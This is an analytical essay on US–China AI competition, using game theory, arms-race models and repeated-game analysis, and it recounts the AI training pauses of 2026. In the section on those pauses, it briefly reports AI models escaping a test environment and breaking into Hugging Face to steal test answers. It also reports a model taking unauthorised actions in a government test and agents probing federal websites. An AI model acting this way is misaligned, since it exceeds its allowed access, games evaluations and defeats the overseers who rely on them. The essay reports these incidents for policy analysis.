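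Anthropic's "weeks" are more believable for hacking, which needs no new factories or crews. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Graylin replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved about as good at this work. But OpenAI is also American, so the comparison is better evidence of how long a company can stay ahead than of how long a country can.

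Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead could achieve. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy argued that a state with much better AI still could not completely dominate a rival able to strike back with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. However, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader might then build enough hardware to make a disarming first strike realistic before its rival could build defences. This is possible, but it would take years of production as well as better AI, and the rival would probably notice.

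The rival might act before then. Hrendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a state would probably be reluctant to attack a nuclear power's data centres, but much more likely to do so if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Fear of a disarming strike could also make governments quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the strike was never feasible, so a mistaken belief in decisive advantage could be nearly as dangerous as a correct one.

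Finally, a country that won the race but lost control of its AI would not be the dominant power. Anthropic expects a lead to allow more time for safety, but it does so only if the leader is willing to slow down and give up some of that lead.

### What China is pursuing

Beijing's main AI policy is the "AI+" initiative, a programme to spread AI through industry and public services. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On AGI, the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which many countries used at once. Transformer also found no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI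 would require. The planned national computing network looks more like a utility than an AGI project, although it might make such a project easier later.

Beijing's treatment of chips is better evidence of its priorities than its documents, because restricting purchases holds back its own developers to some extent. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government made companies seek approval before buying. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had still sold none there. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would probably have taken the chips, but Beijing seems to have put self-sufficiency first.

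China focuses on adoption, but the surveys collected in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* disagree on whether it leads. In one from 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. According to Microsoft's figures from November 2025, 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. China clearly leads in factory robots, with about five times as many as the United States. The US government also wants wide adoption, and its 2025 AI Action Plan promotes exports of American AI, so the two countries also compete for customers elsewhere.

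Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than those in the official documents. On 24 September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". In the plan, AI first learns from people, then assists them by using tools and writing code, and finally learns directly from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses people. Wu said Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan over three years to prepare. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) adds that the company planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, now Z.AI, have also said they want to build AGI.

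The writer Afra, who published Wu's speech in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, considers it the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which reprinted the article, thought Wu seemed sincere but suspected that the speech had more to do with the effect of AI spending on Alibaba's share price. Wu also predicted that five or six cloud platforms would dominate worldwide. If he expects Alibaba to be one of them, he has a strong reason to build even if he does not believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first takes everything.

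It is hard to tell how far China's modest official aims are a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. With more of both, their aims might change. Anthropic points out that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These purchases are good evidence that Beijing wants military AI, but much weaker evidence that it expects a decisive advantage. China seems to want to be a leading AI power but not to be racing for superintelligence yet.

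### Who promoted the race story

American fears of losing an AI race began with a 2017 document in which China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer, drawing on a longer study that its editor co-wrote, lists many times when American companies then used the fear of China to support their requests.

| Date | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
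| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |
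| August 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Election of candidates favourable to the industry |

Altman claimed in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how far the argument about beating China had spread by then. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, senators from both parties said that America had to beat China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

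Critics conclude that the story of a US–China race was largely invented. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race for global dominance a fiction in important respects and says the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Amazon's explanation of its spending in October 2026 fits that view, since it did not mention China.

But the claim that the US is in a race with China may be true even though it serves some companies' interests. Companies with opposite interests make it. Anthropic uses competition with China to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Officials with no commercial stake also appear to have believed it. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with President Biden's senior team came back to China, although such conversations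 are also a way to influence the press and so are imperfect evidence of sincerity. The lobbying record is a good reason to check the companies' claims carefully, but China's conduct is a better test of whether they are true. That conduct supports the idea of a serious contest over AI much more strongly than that of a state-run rush to build AGI.

Talk of a race may also help to create one. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares American and Chinese reactions to DeepSeek, which had trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips with reduced specifications. American officials took this as evidence that export controls leaked, while Chinese state media took it as evidence that the controls had failed. Liu and Widder argue that people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite these as proof of the race. At a 2025 meeting on AI in Shanghai, a Chinese participant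 complained that the American plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

### When the two sides value different prizes

Suppose that only the United States believes the winner takes all. Its payoffs, before accounting for any risk, are the same as in the earlier example: 5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. It will therefore race whatever China does. China cares more about adoption, so it gets 4 from mutual restraint at the frontier but only 3 from racing alone. Because the US will race, China's choice depends on what it thinks an American victory would mean. The numbers below are China's payoffs when the US races.

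| China's view of an American victory | China holds back | China races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome but tolerable | 2 | 1 | The US races alone |
| American domination | 0 | 1 | Both race |

If China fears domination, each country ends up with a payoff of 1, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Mutual restraint fails even if only one country believes that the winner takes all, as long as the other fears being dominated.

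The frontier race in 2026 looks closer to the first row, with American companies spending far more on the largest models and Beijing concentrating on using AI. That arrangement lasts only as long as Beijing doubts that an American victory would be decisive, so American speeches about dominance could draw China into a race it might otherwise have stayed out of. Graylin describes the US as hunting the stag alone while China collects hares. The comparison captures the difference in aims, but it doesn't quite fit, because a stag hunt requires cooperation and the US is betting that it can win alone.

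If both governments believe that the winner takes all, the prisoner's dilemma is much harder to escape. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser is left with almost nothing and waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. Under those assumptions, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a country deploys AGI. Similarly, in the earlier example, if a second racer adds no danger, C does not affect a country's choice when its rival races, but it still does when the rival holds back. A government can therefore ignore C only if it is nearly certain that its rival will race, and the evidence about China does not justify that certainty.

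If neither government expects the winner to take all, the frontier race is more likely to be a trust dilemma. Beijing would also give up fairly little by accepting a limit on the largest training runs, if its official aims are its real ones, but a limit on all AI infrastructure would take away the capacity that AI+ depends on.

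## Restraint over time: how spending spirals and when mutual restraint holds

In the games so far, each country chooses only once, but American and Chinese builders revise their plans several times a year. When choices repeat, each side can respond to what the other has just spent, so spending can climb well past what either first intended. Each side can also punish the other for breaking a promise, which is impossible when both choose only once. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of a one-off race in which companies may keep racing even after the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative. Companies or countries that expect to keep competing have an extra reason to hold back, because breaking a promise could make the race worse later.

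### How spending feeds on itself

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the two for which students of conflict best know him. If *x* and *y* are the levels of arms in two countries, they change over time as follows:

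- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first country arms faster when its rival has more arms (*k*) and when it has a standing grievance (*g*). It arms more slowly when its own arms are already a heavy burden (*a*, which Richardson called fatigue). The corresponding letters for the second country are *l*, *h* and *b*.

If the two countries are identical, each one's spending *x* changes by *g* − (*a* − *k*)*x* a year. If *a* is larger than *k*, spending settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*). In the table, *g* is 10, *k* is 0.2, and both countries start with zero spending.

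| Burden *a* | After 5 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 39 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.22 | 48 | 165 | 500 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 200 | no ceiling |
| 0.18 | 53 | 246 | no ceiling |

Reducing the burden by about a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.22, raises the ceiling fivefold. At 0.20, spending rises by 10 a year forever, and below 0.20 it grows exponentially. A subsidy lowers the burden that the builder feels, so it pushes spending toward a higher ceiling or none at all. The rows are similar for the first few years, so it is hard to tell from early spending figures whether a race has a ceiling.

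A change in one country can change spending in both. Suppose the two have settled at 100 each, both with a burden of 0.30, and the second country's burden then falls to 0.20. The second country's spending rises to 250, and the first country's doubles to 200 even though only its rival's burden has changed. Spending still levels off because *ab* is larger than *kl*, the general condition for stability. It would grow without limit if the second country's burden fell to about 0.13.

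Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support, though he noted that other wars had not followed arms races. Smith explains that this growth is weak evidence, because spending can also grow exponentially when there are pressures inside each country or when both countries are responding to a third. Most surveys of later research find only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Results also depend heavily on which measure of spending researchers use.

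The same ambiguity affects AI infrastructure. American and Chinese spending are both rising fast, which could mean that each country is reacting to the other (a large *k*) or that each has its own reasons to build (a large *g*). Amazon talks about customers and a rare business opportunity, which suggests a large *g*. If *k* is small, Chinese restraint would do little to slow American construction, because demand would be driving it more than rivalry.

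Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations also fit badly when a military technology has increasing returns, meaning each addition makes the next one more useful. Smith cites a 1999 argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that such a race can settle at more than one level, so arms control might move it from a high level to a low one. AI that speeds up AI research probably has increasing returns.

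### How quickly cheating must come to light

Suppose now that the two governments do stop to think, and that they face a prisoner's dilemma in every period. Each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to race forever once it sees the other cheat. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the *discount factor* δ, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. A patient government has a δ close to 1.

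A country that keeps the bargain receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If its rival needs L periods to notice cheating, a cheat receives T for L periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good if

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used earlier (5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race), the right-hand side is one half. If δ is 0.9, 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, so cheating must be detected within six periods for mutual restraint to hold.

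| Case | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest delay that works |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Less patience: δ = 0.8 | 0.50 | 3 periods |
| Milder mutual race: P = 2 | 0.67 | 3 periods |
| Larger temptation: T = 9 | 0.75 | 2 periods |

In the third row, a less harmful race makes restraint harder to keep, because the race is also the punishment for breaking restraint. If a mutual race to build data centres is worth 4 to each country, as in the earlier deadlock example, the threat to resume building deters neither of them. The threat works only where both sides would regret the race, which is more likely for frontier models than for ordinary computing capacity.

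The formula does not include S, the payoff for holding back while the other side cheats, because S does not affect whether a country would gain by cheating. But S matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to sign. Under these payoffs, a country that kept its word for six periods while the other side cheated would receive nothing in each period instead of 3.

Economists first worked out much of this logic for companies that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives a special case of the formula, in which a company that undercuts its one rival takes the whole market until the rival can change its price. For high prices to last, the discount factor must be at least 0.50 with two companies and 0.67 with three, because each of the three has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting.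 Restraint should therefore be easier to sustain between two governments than among more, as long as each can control the several companies that do the building.

Evidence of cheating is often ambiguous. A sudden improvement in a Chinese model might come from a clever algorithm or from a secret cluster of chips. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company loses its sales and cannot tell whether a rival has cut its price or customers have stopped buying. The companies do best by starting a price war after every such loss and keeping it just long enough to deter cheating. Some price wars therefore begin even though no one cheated. If the same holds for AI, an agreement that rests on poor evidence needs a way to restore restraint after a false alarm, which a grim trigger lacks.

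Even if the formula holds, two players may still race, because racing in every period is also an equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 papers in which 2,415 volunteers made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated games with a random end. Cooperation was more common where theory allowed it, but even there it was not always the majority choice. Experienced players responded much more to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, raising that chance from about 10% to about 90% increased estimated first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a player's first game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. The two governments would be much more like players in their first game, so a long shared future may count for less with them than the formula implies. Unlike most volunteers, though, they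 have experts and time to work out the consequences.

### A safety threshold and three kinds of race

In the formula, cheating brings no lasting benefit once the rival has noticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh completed in September 2026, lets a cheat keep the lead it has built and makes the danger depend on how far AI has advanced. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the *capability frontier* is the capability of the leading firm. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *s*, between zero and one, whatever the firms do.

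Disaster is not a risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further beyond the threshold. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The firms can both race at full speed, so that their profits grow at α − β until a disaster, or both advance along the safety threshold at speed *s* and run no risk. Fudenberg and Koh call the second course *pacing*. To compare the two, they calculate an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the true, changing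 hazard. The result then falls into one of three regions:

- **Only racing**, if the effective hazard is below (1 − *s*)(α − β). The extra growth from racing outweighs the danger even when both firms race, so both prefer the race.
- **Racing or pacing**, if it is between (1 − *s*)(α − β) and (1 − *s*)α. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each still does better by racing if its rival will race regardless.
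- **Only pacing**, if it is above (1 − *s*)α. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In the terms used earlier, the low region is a deadlock and the middle one closely resembles a trust dilemma. There is no region where both firms want to pace but cannot. Each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once, so neither gains a head start by cheating. This largely removes the temptation that defines a prisoner's dilemma.

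The table applies the cutoffs to an invented example, in which a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 15%. The percentages in the last three columns are effective hazards per year.

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of full speed | below 3.75% | 3.75% to 15% | above 15% |
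| Half of full speed | below 2.5% | 2.5% to 10% | above 10% |
| Three quarters of full speed | below 1.25% | 1.25% to 5% | above 5% |

In the model, faster safety progress favours pacing, even though it makes racing less dangerous, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. Patience usually favours pacing too, since the worst hazards come late in a race. However, when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost full speed.

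Restraint also depends on the starting point. If the frontier is only a little above the threshold, two evenly matched firms can pause and wait for safety to catch up. If it is far above, they would have to give up so much growth and face so much danger while waiting that they keep racing instead. A joint slowdown therefore becomes harder to start the longer the two sides delay. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader either waits immediately or races a little further first. For the two countries, this would mean Washington letting China catch up, which few American supporters of a slowdown would find easy to accept.

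The threat of a race can also sustain pacing when profits take a more general form. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *s*)α, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to a mutual race at every point, and a grim trigger is then enough to sustain it.

### Hidden models

All of this assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival's AI is. In practice, companies develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore extend *Cooperating against Catastrophe* so that an AI model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag of L. A firm that cheats can then develop AI at full speed for that long without being noticed. By the time its rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead of L(1 − *s*), which it keeps.

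Whatever the lag, firms cannot sustain pacing below the lower cutoff and can sustain it above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, provided that the hazard always stays below (1 − *s*)α, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag, which is very sensitive to the hazard. In the example above, with safety at half speed, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about 11 months if the hazard is 3% a year and almost five years if it is 5%. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators who track their internal models.

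The players in this model are profit-maximising firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might also apply to US–China competition. A government would presumably care about harm to its citizens as well as lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting that harm would make pacing easier to support. But a government that feared military inferiority would also value its own capability more, which means a larger α and raises both cutoffs. The model also assumes that both players know the hazard. Washington and Beijing may disagree about it by a factor of ten, and could then believe they were in different regions of the model.

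Pausing may also be harder to reverse than the model allows. An earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats stopping as permanent, since a firm that has dispersed its teams and equipment may be unable to restart. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and stops too, and in the meantime it remains exposed to any disaster the rival might cause. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, neither wants to stop first, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. If they learn quickly enough, both always stop eventually, but each would still prefer to stop second.

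Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If each thinks it fairly likely that the other never would, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, a modest improvement in monitoring could make an immediate joint stop harder to sustain, although a large enough improvement would make it sustainable again. Faster detection means that a firm that stops can expect a quicker response, but also that a firm that waits for proof before stopping loses less by waiting, and for some detection speeds the second effect is larger.

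### A win that ends the game

In these models, restraint holds only if the victim of cheating can retaliate later. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have nothing to fear from retaliation. If both governments knew when one of them would gain such an advantage, neither would hold back in the final period. Neither could then be rewarded for restraint in the period before, and the same reasoning would rule out restraint in every earlier period. Companies face a milder version of this problem. Ivaldi and colleagues find that collusion is harder in innovative markets, because a drastic innovation reduces both the value of future cooperation and the harm that rivals can do to the innovator.

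Nobody knows the date, however, and uncertainty makes the problem one of degree. Suppose that in each period of undetected cheating, the cheat has a probability *w* of winning outright, after which it receives T forever. The condition for restraint becomes

[δ(1 − *w*)]ᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

so the chance of a decisive win works exactly like impatience. With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the longest acceptable delay falls from six periods to three if *w* is 10%, and to one if *w* is 30%. Above about 44%, no delay of even one period is short enough. A bigger prize makes matters worse. If the winner received 10 per period instead of 5, a 10% chance of winning would be enough to cut the acceptable delay to a single period.

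The objection is therefore correct in principle, but its importance depends on how fast a cheat could win compared with how fast its rival could detect the cheating. *w* is the chance of winning in one period, so it is much smaller when the period is a week than when it is a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if checks worked almost in real time, a cheat would have to complete its decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. That seems implausible for most of the routes to dominance discussed earlier. In Sytsma's simulations, for example, an overwhelming economic lead took about a decade to build. A sudden leap in hacking ability or in AI research itself would leave much less time to detect cheating, and checks on compute that work almost in real time do not yet exist.

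*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long a mutual pause can last. In its main example, one country is six months behind when both pause, and much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader. If it cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so if it starts cheating in month 24, it needs only 5.7 months. As this catch-up time shrinks, the two countries have less time to respond to cheating and must pay for more monitoring. After about 19 months, the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, and monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start.

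These dates come from assumed payoffs and an imagined scenario, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. Under the same assumptions, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So China's shortage of advanced chips, which gives Washington a reason to think it can win, would also make a mutual pause easier to keep.

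## Acting alone: slowing down first, or slowing the rival

Washington and Beijing have no agreement to pause, so for now each can only act alone, either by slowing down and hoping the other follows or by trying to slow the other. Americans tried both in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training for weeks at a time, and the US government tightened its limits on China's access to chips.

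### Why nobody wants to go first

Unilateral restraint means slowing down without a promise that the rival will do the same. A company that tries it may lose customers to a better model, along with the revenue that would have paid for its next data centre. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. After the 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, no lab paused. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. According to DigiconAsia, Anthropic expected the same problem between countries, because American or Chinese restraint could break down if one side feared falling behind.

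How bad it is to stop first depends on the game. Suppose the rival can see that a country has stopped and believes it will stay stopped. In the earlier example with a disaster cost of 10, which is a prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 4 if it keeps racing and 3 if it stops too. It therefore keeps racing, and the country that stopped gets −1, rather than the −0.2 it would have got if both had raced.

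If a disaster means a loss of 30, the game is a trust dilemma, and once one country stops, its rival does better by following (3) than by racing on (2). The first country to stop gets 3 if the rival follows and −3 if it doesn't, compared with −2.6 if both race. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being followed is above about 7%. That threshold is low, but it applies only if the rival can see that the first country has stopped, which it rarely can when models are unreleased. Each side would still prefer to stop second, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

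### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading American labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

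The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI so that safety work can keep up. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories also said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

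OpenAI then slowed down alone, to a limited extent. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Safer development may therefore need more AI infrastructure for the same amount of research.

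Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two late-July incidents, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

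OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with similar failures of their own systems, which explains the timing of their pauses at least as well as imitation does. Anthropic's pause may well have begun before OpenAI announced its own. Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses. Coverage of them mentions no matching step by Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

OpenAI paused again in September, after finding that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It said that it would resume only when it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At a staff meeting earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on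 rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

None of this slowed construction. The four largest American spenders all gave higher spending figures for 2026 in October than they had in January. OpenAI had other uses for any chips freed by a pause in training, because it was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some dangerous work for a few weeks without its business collapsing. They are very weak evidence about a year-long pause, or about whether a company would stop for a danger it had not yet seen in its own systems.

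### An experiment on falling behind

The companies' behaviour doesn't settle whether restraint spreads, but the laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han may offer more evidence. In it, volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Each pair played at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game averaged about nine rounds.

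In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who had advanced further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A setback wiped out all of a player's points. Its probability was the maximum risk for that group multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe.

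Over an average game, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each (50 + 9). Two who are always unsafe each earn 68 (50 + 18) times their chance of avoiding a setback, so they do worse than the safe pair once the maximum risk passes about 13%. The paper's formulas also show what kind of game the players face if each must be always safe or always unsafe. The researchers did not test the 30% case.

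| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma |

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both of the others. Unsafe play was therefore only modestly less common in the trust dilemma than in the deadlock, even though the payoff from mutual safety was more than twice that from a mutual unsafe race in the 60% group, and almost nine times as large in the 90% group.

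The opponent's previous move mattered more. In the simpler statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent played unsafe as after the opponent played safe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed models, where it applied to pairs who had both just played safe. Among players who had just played unsafe while their opponent played safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

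Safe play tended to bring safe play in return, which is some encouragement for anyone considering slowing down first. But the volunteers saw each other's choices after every round, and AI companies don't. The paper's theoretical analysis also shows how unconditional restraint can be exploited. Against a player who is always safe, a single unsafe move in the first round is enough to finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round game, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Always playing safe was therefore never stable once players could vary their choices. At a maximum risk of 90%, the stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the opponent. If the same applies to AI companies, a lab that slows down should say what would make it speed up again.

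### Which steps one company can take

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for slowing down first. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued for changing course because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident might take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

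Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the design of its successors, and pacing of the whole frontier.

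| Step | Whom it binds now | What it needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement (July) | Nobody | Support from Washington and other governments |
| Training pauses (August and September) | The company that pauses, for as long as it chooses | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise | A law or agreement covering its rivals |
| Limits shared by companies in democracies | Nobody | Rivals' consent and government help with antitrust law |
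| Global coordination | Nobody | Agreement with China and a way to check it |
| Five elements of a US law (November) | Nobody, though Anthropic has begun some voluntarily | An act of Congress |
| White House Accord (September) | Its signatories, voluntarily | Standards, auditors and some penalty for non-compliance |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Amodei, the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. In December, Reuters reported (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls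 are due a month later. Outside scrutiny spread from one company's promise to commitments by several within a few months, though it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

The deadlines concern scrutiny and don't limit speed. Three days before the signing, AP quoted Trump as saying the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot". So far, companies have found it much easier to follow one another in using inspectors than in pausing.

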